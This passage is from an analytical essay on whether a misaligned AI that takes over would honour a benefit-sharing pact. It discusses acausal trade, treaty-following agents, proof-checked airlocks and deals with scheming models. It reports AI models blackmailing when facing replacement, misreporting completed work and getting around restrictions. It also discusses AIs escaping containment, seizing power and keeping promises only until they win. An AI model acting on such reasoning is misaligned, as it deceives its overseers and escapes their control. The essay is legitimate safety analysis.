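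The Black Hills of South Dakota are a more mixed case. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved them for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million, most of it interest, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land back. The Sioux were no better able to fight the American army in 1980 than in 1877, but they won the award because the United States had courts that could rule against it. An AI victor might have no such court, and if it did, it would be responding to its own makeup rather than to anything the signatories could do to it.

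In all these cases the stronger side had made the deal itself, so the historical record probably makes an AI victor's compliance look more likely than it is.

### What humans could do for it

In the first months after a takeover, an AI might need people to run power stations, mine copper and repair cooling systems. If their work was worth 300 units to it, it would have a reason to spend up to 300 units on keeping them healthy and willing to work, whether or not a sharing agreement had ever existed. It would also support different people from those named in the agreement, since an electrician would be more useful to it than a finance minister.

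Economists have shown that even a worker who is worse than another at everything can gain from trading with them, because the better worker has limited time. So an AI might always have some use for human labour. But the theory doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them because their work was worth less than their feed cost.

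The agreement could help human workers to organise. If ten thousand engineers refused to work until the AI paid the agreed shares, they would already have a demand and wouldn't have to negotiate one among themselves while the AI watched. But any other well-known demand would work equally well, and a strike would be effective only until the AI had robots that could do the job.

### Other AI systems, aliens and the cosmic host

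An AI that has beaten every power on Earth might still meet an equal, such as a rival AI or a civilisation from another star. If it expects to need that equal's trust, it might want a record of treating weaker beings well.

However, treating humans well may be poor evidence of how an AI will treat its equals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare some AI systems to a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works. They think two superintelligent AIs might be able to read each other's minds well enough to detect such selective honesty directly, in which case neither would need to know how the other had treated its makers. If they couldn't read each other's minds, an AI might find it easier to kill its humans and fake evidence that they were thriving than to treat them well.

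Alien visitors who were fond of other species could also give the AI a reason to share by buying a living human population from it, as a museum might buy a rare orchid. They would presumably care about the humans, not about whether two governments had once signed a treaty, so this reason too would remain without the agreement.

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives the most general version of the idea. His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of distant civilisations, superintelligent AIs, people running a simulation of this world, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, in which case it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations.

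The host could influence an AI on Earth without coming here. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere. A distant civilisation could make some if it predicts that the AI is following the host's norms, and none otherwise. Bostrom expects superintelligent AIs to understand such norms better than people do, and to follow them if doing so is prudent. If the only reasons to comply are moral, an AI would also need moral motives. The host's influence would also depend on what the AI wants. An AI that wants only to count the sand on Boracay has little to gain from a civilisation in another galaxy, because all that sand is on Earth.

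It is hard to guess how the host's norms would apply to a sharing agreement. Bostrom compares humanity to a new immigrant, who may have moral reason to obey laws that she had no part in making. This comparison would support the signatories' case if the host told newcomers to respect local agreements. But the laws in his comparison are the host's, and the host might give little weight to a deal between two governments on one planet. Bostrom also considers a host made up mostly of AI systems that escaped their makers' intentions. If these systems all had similar goals, he thinks they might prefer the next AI to escape as well. They would then be unlikely to punish it for leaving its makers with 1 unit each.

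An AI that took the cosmic host seriously might have reason to be cautious, modest and kind. The agreement would give it a further reason only if the host cared about promises between third parties. Even then, the host might judge that an AI that usurped power had broken no promise.

### FairBot and the hitchhiker

Some decision theorists think rational agents can cooperate without punishment, as long as each can predict the other. They often start from the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Whatever his partner does, a prisoner serves one year less by informing. Two selfish prisoners therefore both inform, although each would serve less time if both stayed silent.

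Yudkowsky and Soares describe research at their institute, MIRI, in which computer programs play this game after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even when they are written in different programming languages.

This is surprising, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of logic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the programs' code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so both FairBots find the proof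 and cooperate.

FairBot would also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely exploit such a program. MIRI designed another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but exploits some that would cooperate regardless. An AI that only wanted resources would rather be PrudentBot.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar problem about promises. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to town for $1,000, payable at a cash machine when they arrive. The driver is an excellent judge of character and will take him only if she expects him to pay. Once he reaches the cash machine, he is better off keeping his money. But if he were the sort of person who would keep it, the driver would have left him in the desert.

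An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew which situation it was in. It pays because, in the desert, it would have chosen to be someone who pays. An AI victor is like someone already at the cash machine, since it has 10,000 units and no longer needs anyone. If it is updateless, it might ask what policy it would have chosen before it won.

The answer depends on whether the AI's makers based their decision to build it on a prediction that it would keep the agreement. If a driver picks up everybody, including people she expects to cheat her, a hitchhiker who knows this gets the ride either way, so even an updateless one would keep his money. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would see its makers as this kind of driver, because they would have released almost any AI, whether or not it was going to share. People can't read an AI's mind well enough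 to predict what it will do after it becomes superintelligent, so their decision to build it can't depend on what it will do then.

Now suppose two drivers agree that anyone who reaches the town must pay them both. This gives the hitchhiker no new reason to pay unless the drivers also start leaving behind people who won't. Likewise, a sharing agreement could give an updateless AI a reason to share if the signatories promised not to release any system until they had verified that it would share, and if they were able to verify this. Soares adds that people who understood an AI's mind that well could probably build one that wanted to share anyway.

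### Soares and his critics

Humans might still be able to compensate the AI from other possible futures, in which they succeed in building AI that shares their values and go on to control a large part of the universe. Matolcsi (2024) makes this proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replying to Soares's argument that decision theory gives such an AI no reason to be generous.

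These humans would run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI took over in a simulation but left people alive and free on Earth, and altered its own code so that it could never harm them later, the humans would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise it would get at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares the Earth, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it values every planet equally, it should spare the Earth as long as the chance that it is in such a simulation is above 1 in 11.

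Matolcsi admits that no trick is involved, despite the title. In effect, the humans who succeed are giving something up to rescue the ones who fail. This is acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

Soares replied in the comments that the simulations add nothing to the argument, and Matolcsi agrees in the case of an AI that simply maximises expected resources. Only the total amount humans offer matters to such an AI, not how many simulated copies share it. Let *P* be the chance that humans win. The AI should make a sacrifice if *P* times the amount offered is greater than (1 − *P*) times the sacrifice. If humans have a 1% chance of winning, they must offer more than 99 planets to save one. If they have a one-in-a-million chance, they must offer about a million planets, which is still a tiny part of a single galaxy.

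The same formula gives a much less favorable result for a sharing agreement. If the odds were even, human winners would have to give more than 5,000 units to get 5,000 from an AI that values every unit equally. If humans' chance of winning were one in three or less, all 10,000 units wouldn't be enough. Matolcsi agrees with Soares that humans can't get half the universe by offering less than half, so he asks for only one planet.

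Soares raised several further objections.

- Humans who win may not know what the AI that killed the others wanted. Some AI systems would make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the winners could simulate how misaligned AIs arise and pay a fair sample of them, so that each kind could expect its share.
- The winners may have better uses for their planets. Matolcsi thinks that at least some of them would pay, because many people would obviously give up a few planets to save the Earth, and promises to do so himself.
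- The chance that humans win may be far smaller than it looks. Someone might give humanity even odds only because they don't know whether the problem is easy or hopeless. If it is hopeless, humans might survive in almost none of the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum physics describe. Soares calculates that if survival needed 75 coin-flips to come up right, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for the others.

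Matolcsi found that last figure hard to believe, because a war over Taiwan could halt chip production and change everything, and because someone who thought the result was so nearly fixed would have little reason to work on AI safety. Soares replied that the figure was not an estimate but the threshold at which the trade could no longer secure a star, and that, looking back 50 years, things very likely could have gone differently in enough ways. While the two were negotiating a bet, Soares withdrew another argument, that simulators couldn't aim their simulations accurately enough at AI systems that really arise. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to selling humans to aliens, who might have strange plans for them.

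Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get humans a large share of an AI's resources, but thinks a tiny share may be enough to keep them alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, so it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Almost any reason to keep people alive would justify so small a loss, including acausal trade, aliens, simulations, or a slight fondness for people. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a reason and that it would be enough to keep people alive through the expansion.

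A tiny motive to spare people wouldn't stop an AI from killing them if that helped it to take over, and it might keep the survivors in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Greenblatt still expects that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people will die, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, and the chance of trade with humans who had survived in other worlds at only 1%.

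Even if Greenblatt is right, the signatories would get very little of what they agreed on. A billionth of 10,000 units is 0.00001 units, and the agreement requires 500 million times as much. An AI could spare everyone on Earth for the reasons he gives and still break the agreement almost completely. Those reasons would also apply if there were no agreement.

Large shares are more realistic if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy. An AI that only wants to survive gains very little from a second galaxy. Matolcsi suggests guaranteeing the survival of any such AI that hands power to a successor with human values, as long as the successor protects it. An AI that merely spared the Earth would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that did neither would have at most 25%. Such an AI might sensibly give up nearly everything for guaranteed survival rather than settle for a 50% chance.

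### A promise to the AI's goals

The signatories could build a trade like this into the agreement. They might promise that a winning human power will spend 2,500 units on the goals of any AI that would have kept the agreement if the AI had won. The AI wouldn't have to register or sign anything. If this clause gave a victorious AI a reason to share, the AI would not have that reason without the agreement, unless others had independently made the same offer.

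The signatories could gain a great deal from the clause. If an AI has a 30% chance of winning and would ignore the basic pledge, the pledge is worth as much to each power as 388 units for certain. If the clause persuaded the AI to comply, the agreement would be worth about 3,300, even though a human winner would have less to divide after paying the AI. If a human winner paid an AI that would not have shared had it won, the value would fall to about 318.

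The clause can work only if the AI believes that humans had a real chance of winning, and that a human winner would pay if and only if it had correctly worked out that this AI would have shared. If the winner paid every AI, or guessed at random which ones would have shared, the AI would have nothing to gain by sharing. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of winning. An AI that values every unit equally would need to be about 86% confident that the payment would come and would depend on its own conduct. An AI with logarithmic utility would need to be only about 4% confident. If the signatories wanted just 100 units from the AI and offered 100 in return, these figures would be 43% and 0.1%.

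The AI must also still care about the 2,500 units after it has won. By then it knows that humans didn't win here, so the units can exist only in a simulator's world, in a parallel one, or in a possibility that never happened. An updateless AI might still value them, but an AI that cared only about what its actions caused in the real world would not, unless it suspected that it was in a simulation. Some commenters on Matolcsi's post doubted that updateless reasoning is right even for humans. One of them no longer fully endorsed it but still thought it better than any other specific theory.

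The hardest part may be believing that a human winner would keep the promise. The winner would hold nearly everything and would owe 2,500 units to the goals of a defeated AI that couldn't complain. People doubt an AI victor's word because it would be in the same position. Matolcsi worries that in a million years, safe and happy, he might no longer want to keep his promise, so he wants it to bind his future self. A commenter asked why that should work, since an adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it. An AI therefore has more reason to believe an offer of ten planets than an offer of a quarter of everything, but ten planets won't persuade it to give the signatories half of what it holds.

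## Whether an AI can be made a party in advance

If an AI victor owes nothing because it never agreed, drafters might try to get its agreement. They can't do this before the AI exists, but its makers will probably deal with it for some time before it controls most of the world's resources. During that time, the makers could build it to follow the agreement or ask it to join. If neither works, they can still make their own promises about what they will build.

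### Building the treaty into the AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that loyally carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. (An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its own, for example by sending messages or running programs.) One use they have in mind is agreements to share the benefits of AI. A country that is behind in AI may doubt that the leader will still share them once it is far ahead, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think such agents could make the leader's promise nearly irrevocable.

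In their simplest design, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it acts. Suppose a treaty says that no signatory may own more than half of the world's lithium mines, and a state tells its agent to buy some more. The agent would go through these steps:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal, or any step towards it, might break the treaty.
2. It finds the clause that might apply and works out the plausible readings, such as whether a mine on a 99-year lease counts as owned.
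3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the purchase is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. It then either goes ahead or refuses, and it may suggest another plan.

Doing this for every action would take a lot of resources. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could rely on a rough sense of when the law matters, as people do, or look up how other agents resolved similar cases.

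The agent wouldn't be a party to the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi don't treat AI systems as "duty-bearing" legal actors, and argue that the law should attribute an agent's acts to the state that deploys it. The agent is a means for the state to keep its word, like a speed limiter in a lorry. This avoids the question of whether an AI can owe anything, but it also leaves an AI victor under no obligation. If the AI shared, it would be because its makers had built it to. If it didn't, the state would be in breach, provided the state still existed.

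Their proposal adapts an earlier one, law-following AI, which gives AI systems legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants thought these duties could draw attention away from the developers. Others doubted that duties without rights would work, since an AI accused of breaking the law might need a lawyer and an appeal to get a fair hearing. A more radical group wanted AI systems to have property rights, so that those with goals of their own could trade with people instead of fighting them. Such rights would also make it easier to reserve a share for an AI that joined a sharing agreement.

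The lithium treaty suits this design because the agent can comply by refusing to buy, but a sharing agreement mostly requires the winner to do something. Maas and Olasunkanmi say that a treaty could compel actions as well as forbid them, but the check they describe runs when the agent is about to accept a goal or act. An agent that kept its winnings might never trigger it. Drafters could fix this by requiring a transfer every January and having the agent check for required actions it hasn't taken.

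A harder gap to close is that a treaty ends if all its parties agree to end it. An AI that came to run both the United States and China could have both countries agree to abolish the pledge, and then keep everything without violating its terms.

### Trained habits and locks

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the reasoning step "merely advanced prompt engineering". They argue that a language model predicts text and doesn't weigh legal risk as a judge would, so anyone relying on this step is hoping that the model will output a refusal. They would rather limit the accounts, tools and networks that the agent can reach.

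An agent could refuse reliably without thinking like a judge, and Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open whether states would accept that. But they give several reasons to doubt that today's models are reliable enough. In 2025, AI-written entries in the Jessup moot court competition, a mock international trial for law students, earned average to superior marks, but the judges found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law but had not used it. The models had instead searched the literature generally and relied on nonprofits' reports where they needed evidence of what states do. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent might assume an unlikely fact that would make its government's plan legal.

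*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a lock of the kind that Osmond and Jego seem to want. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and must attach a mathematical proof to each action, showing that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to arrange a trip for at most €2,000, using only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the AI can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the booking doesn't go through. The AI then asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5, which is below the family's minimum.

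This protection works even against a malicious agent, but only because the agent can't reach the world except through the Airlock. An AI that has won control has either escaped the Airlock or taken over the computers it runs on. Technical barriers like this are probably more dependable than trained habits while people are in charge, but only a trained habit might still work once the AI is in charge.

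### Devices that bind the powers

Forethought suggests that the two powers could use AI to commit themselves to the deal. Besides the automatic retaliation and joint military force described earlier, each power could install AI systems that would harm its own side if it broke the deal, for example by wrecking its data centres. Each side would inspect the other's systems, although Forethought admits that it could be hard to verify what those systems would do.

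A different problem with a jointly built enforcer is that everyone will want to capture it if it is strong enough to enforce the deal. Forethought thinks this may matter less for an enforcer run by AI, because the two powers would design its motivations together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, so that each depends on the other. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would be enough, but is more hopeful than not.

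These devices are meant to restrain human governments, with AI as the guard. A device that could wreck data centres would restrain a victorious AI only if the AI needed those data centres and couldn't disconnect the device. If the guard itself took over, its makers could rely only on the motivations they had tried to give it.

The designs that might still work after an AI victory all depend on training, and a misaligned AI is one whose training has already failed in some way. This problem is worse if the systems that seize power are also less likely to follow the pledge. Suppose developers get 90% of their AI systems to follow it. If the other 10% are no more likely than the rest to take over, 90% of AI victors will share. With a 30% chance of an AI victor, the pledge is then worth about 3,210 certain units to each power. But whatever leads a system to seize power may usually spoil its training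 on the pledge too. If only 10% of AI victors share, the pledge is worth about 490 units, not much more than the 388 if none do.

The lower figure looks more realistic for usurpers. A delegate or successor can gain power without disobeying anyone, so its rise is weaker evidence that its training failed.

### Asking for a promise

A developer who can't build an AI that is sure to share might look for one that keeps its word. *Honorable AI*, an online post by Kaarel, proposes finding an AI that is about as intelligent as a person, could quickly become capable of taking over the world, and is trustworthy enough to keep a promise even in extreme situations. The developers would tell it that humanity is probably about to lose control to another AI, and offer it a deal.

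The AI would promise to destroy every attempt to build AGI for 1,000 years, while otherwise disturbing human life as little as possible. It would then divide the universe into two halves with roughly equal resources, leave for one with its own kind, and let humans have the other. In return, the developers would connect it to the outside world and stop trying to restrain it. If it refused, they would let it carry on with its life for a while but eventually pause its world, for fear that it was becoming able to escape.

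The winner keeps half, as in the basic pledge. But here the AI makes the promise itself, so it couldn't later say it had never agreed.

Kaarel points out that dishonest AI systems would also say yes. The promise is meant to change what honourable systems do rather than reveal which systems are already kind. Most honourable systems wouldn't treat humans nearly so well if they hadn't promised to. Kaarel imagines an AI that never lies and can turn itself into someone who will do a particular thing. It must answer the offer with a truthful yes or no. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it commits itself to the task and then says yes.

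The hard part is finding such an AI. Kaarel imagines simulating the evolution of many civilisations and reading what their members write about promises in strange situations, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. The developers would reject anyone who hadn't thought carefully about keeping their word or had a poor record of doing so. Kaarel guesses that at least one in ten billion minds of human-level intelligence produced this way would be honourable enough. If the true figure is one in ten billion, even a test that passed every honourable mind and wrongly passed only one in a billion of the rest would let through ten unsuitable minds for each honourable one. A commenter gives a higher estimate, between one in ten million and one in a thousand.

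Kaarel calls the plan silly, guesses that learning how to make an honourable AI could take a century, and doesn't think Anthropic, for example, could come close to carrying it out during a race. The post's main source of hope is that some humans would make and keep a promise like this to aliens. Yet when pressed, Kaarel couldn't name anyone more than 90% likely to do so, and wasn't ready to make the promise either.

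### Keepers and breakers

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar bargain. A laboratory has a young AI, and a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and the young AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain if the laboratory let the AI grow and the AI later shared what it won.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the AI might be able to bind itself, but the laboratory couldn't distinguish an AI that had done so from one that was lying, or from one that sincerely but wrongly believed it had bound itself. The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but the laboratory couldn't tell whether they worked. The AI could also help build safeguards, but if it was clever enough to design good ones, it could make them easy to bypass later.

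This is a strong reason not to rely on the AI's promise, but the promise may still bind. A woman who borrows money from a stranger owes it even if the stranger had no way to judge her honesty. Likewise, the signatories could have a valid promise from an AI even if they had very little idea whether the AI would keep it.

Their other objection does bear on whether the promise binds. They think a superintelligence may differ so much from the young AI it grew out of that it should count as a different person, so they compare the young AI's promises to a four-year-old's. Under American law, a child can usually get out of a contract but becomes bound by confirming it as an adult. Developers could partly address the objection in a similar way, by asking an AI to renew its promise each time it became much more capable. Each renewal would come from a mind closer to the one that would have to keep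 the promise. But the last renewal would have to come while people could still stop the AI, and the greatest change might come after that.

Kaarel replies that the AI might not need to change very much. Someone as capable as a top human thinker, but who ran 100 times faster and could copy themselves, might get AI banned in about a year. So the deal could forbid the AI from improving itself much until it had finished the task. That helps with a 1,000-year ban, but a division of the universe has to last indefinitely, and the AI will presumably want to grow at some point.

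The commenter TsviBT also doubts that a wiser mind should keep every promise it made earlier. He would keep his commitments to humans in general, but he thinks it would probably be right to break a deal with aliens who eat babies. An AI that came to see human life the way he sees those aliens might break its promise on principle.

### Assent from training or fear

If a developer trains a model to answer "I agree" whenever its input contains the text of the sharing agreement, that answer is not the model's own. But people whose parents raised them to be honest can still make promises, and training shapes nearly everything a model does. If training alone were enough to invalidate a promise, no AI could ever make one.

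It seems more useful to ask whether the AI's answer depends on the terms. Developers could offer different deals to many copies of a model, including some terrible ones. If the model agreed to give up 99% of its winnings as readily as 50%, its answer probably wouldn't count as agreement. If it turned down bad terms, asked for changes and gave sensible reasons, the case that it had agreed would be much stronger, even though the preferences behind those reasons came from training.

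Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses paying misaligned AI systems that are still too weak to take over, in return for help against more dangerous ones. It warns that a model might accept such a deal for no particular reason, or accept it in one conversation and act in another as though it hadn't. Only one of a model's several personas might have agreed, so acceptance by such a model would not reliably commit the model as a whole.

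How a promise is made may matter too. A commenter on *Honorable AI* cites an experiment by the economists Charness and Dufwenberg (2010), which found that people were no kinder after making a "bare promise", which is much like ticking a box. Promises did make a difference when people made them in their own words to the person relying on them. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI systems, but it is a reason to negotiate with them rather than just present them with a form.

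Fear is a more serious problem for *Honorable AI*, because in the main version of the plan the developers make their offer to a copy of the AI and delete the copy if it says no. Kaarel accepts that some otherwise honourable minds might feel free to lie to people who put them in that position. Forethought notes that courts can release people from contracts made under duress.

Hume holds that a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee owes it, while a victim who promises a robber money owes nothing. One plausible explanation is that the surgeon didn't cause the wound. The developers resemble the surgeon in that they may have had nothing to do with the rival AI that threatens everyone, and their offer of half the universe is generous. But they also resemble the robber, because they made the copy and, as Kaarel concedes, deleting it would be their own doing.

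The developers could fix much of this by making it safe to refuse. Kaarel considers letting the copy live for a long time in a community of its own if it turns the offer down. The developers still wouldn't have to give it any power. Similarly, a bank doesn't threaten applicants by declining to hire those who won't promise to look after customers' money. The AI's assent is most convincing if refusing would only deny it power it never had.

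An AI that had agreed freely might still say it had made a mistake, since it gave up half of everything before it had owned anything. Forethought suggests that parties could let a future AI model they had agreed on cancel a deal it judged poorly conceived. That could be a sensible safeguard between two people, but after an AI victory the judge would probably be the victor or something it controlled.

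### From one model to the next

Suppose a company's fourth model joins the agreement and its sixth model takes over the world. If the company made the sixth by training the fourth further, the two might be similar enough to count as one individual, who would still have to keep the promise. If the company trained the sixth from scratch on new data, the two might have little in common except a brand name, which wouldn't be enough to bind the sixth to the fourth's promise.

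A model normally doesn't remember earlier conversations, so Redwood Research suggests ways to remind it of a deal. The developer could put a summary at the start of later conversations, or train the model on documents about the negotiation. The developer could also use these methods to tell a later model what an earlier one had promised. But a later model that learns of a promise this way hasn't made it, just as a woman who finds a letter in which her grandfather promised his watch to a friend hasn't made that promise herself, even if she decides to hand over the watch.

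The developer could go further and train the new model to believe it had made the promise. That would be a lie, and the model might find out. Redwood Research warns that it will be harder to make credible deals with AI systems that know developers are trying to teach them made-up facts.

Carrying a promise over from one model to the next may also conflict with another safety measure. Redwood Research suggests changing major parts of the training between generations, so that a misaligned model can't count on its successor to share its goals. The successor would then also be less likely to care about its predecessor's promises. It would be safer to ask each new model for its own agreement, and to keep any model that refuses out of positions of power.

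The deals that Redwood Research describes wouldn't by themselves make a victorious AI share. The AI's payment would go to a foundation that represents its interests, and would mostly stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI has a reason to cooperate because it would own part of a future in which humans are in control. That might persuade a weak AI to help prevent a takeover, but an AI that has already taken over would have no such reason to cooperate.

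### What the makers owe

A company can break a sharing agreement long before anyone wins. If it has promised to do what it can to make the winner share, it should try to build AI systems that would honour the pledge, and it shouldn't release a system that it has good reason to think would ignore the pledge. States would have a similar duty, because Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. A government that knowingly let a company release an AI likely to take everything would find it hard to claim good faith.

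Developers should be careful about which promises they make. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes an old point from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't keep it, and applies it to AI agents. A chatbot, for example, might offer to remind someone of an appointment tomorrow when it has no way of running then. A company that guaranteed that its AI would share would be making the same sort of promise, because developers don't yet know how to build AI agents that reliably do what their principals intend, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues say. But a company can promise to make an effort, and it can promise not to release a system.

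In practice, a signatory company might owe the others at least this much:

- It trains its models on the agreement, asks each one for its assent, and tells the other signatories about any refusal.
- It guards its models against theft, because a thief may not have signed anything.
- It lets outside inspectors test each model before release, and delays the release if the results are bad.

Delay may be worth more to the signatories than training. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of an AI victor from 30% to 10% raises the value of the pledge from 388 units to 2,130, even if no AI shares. If the chance stayed at 30%, about 73% of AI victors would have to comply to produce the same gain, and nobody knows how to achieve that rate.

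But if a signatory waits a year, a company that never signed may win the race with an AI that nobody asked to share. A signatory could reasonably insist that it only has to wait if others do too. The agreement would then have to cover almost everyone able to build such an AI, including university laboratories that hadn't heard of the agreement, and would start to resemble a treaty to end the race.

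Suing the company after an AI had taken everything would be pointless. Insurance might not help much either. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues report that cybersecurity insurance doesn't seem to have led companies to improve their security, and no insurer could pay out after an AI takeover. Any penalty would have to come before a takeover. For example, each company could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it released a model without the agreed tests.

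### What tests can show

Such tests would have to identify which models would break the pledge. In games run by Shi and colleagues, today's models often departed from the actions they had announced. The researchers examined every combination of announcements in each game, with groups of different sizes, and classified each departure by whether it helped or harmed the model and the group. Models that broke their announcements about equally often differed considerably in the kinds of departure they made. The overall rate of broken promises is therefore a poor test, because a model that breaks its word to help others is much less worrying for the signatories than one that does so to help itself.

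*Empty Commitments* examines a more basic problem, which is whether a model knows what it is able to do. Its experiments vary an agent's abilities, such as whether it has memory that lasts between sessions, and measure whether the model knows which ones it has. A model that doesn't know whether it will remember a conversation is badly placed to make large commitments. The paper also cites 2026 studies in which agents agreed to instructions about how to do a task and then broke them, or claimed to have completed work they hadn't.

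Maas and Olasunkanmi describe higher-pressure tests in which leading models faced replacement or learned that their company's aims had changed. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. In other experiments, AI agents were much more willing than human agents to go along with requests to cheat. This is a problem for using AIs as delegates, since a company's board might ask its AI to find a way out of the pledge.

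An AI could also ignore the pledge without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a company tells an agent to grow the business, and the agent works around a restriction on a website instead of stopping. If the agent never promised to respect the restriction, it hasn't broken its word. But it might work around a duty to share in the same way.

None of the models in these experiments had much power, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI would behave after winning. A model that is careless about promises in a game might take a promise about half the universe more seriously. Good behaviour may be even less informative than bad. Suppose half of all AI systems would share after winning and half wouldn't, but both kinds keep 99% of their promises while people can still shut them down. A developer could watch one of these systems for years without learning which kind it was.

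A commenter on *Honorable AI* thinks AI systems may be easier to test than people, because researchers can put thousands of identical copies into strange situations, and no copy remembers earlier trials. This should expose models that break promises carelessly, and perhaps dishonest ones that can't recognise a test. But a dishonest model that suspected a test would have good reason to keep its word until it had won.
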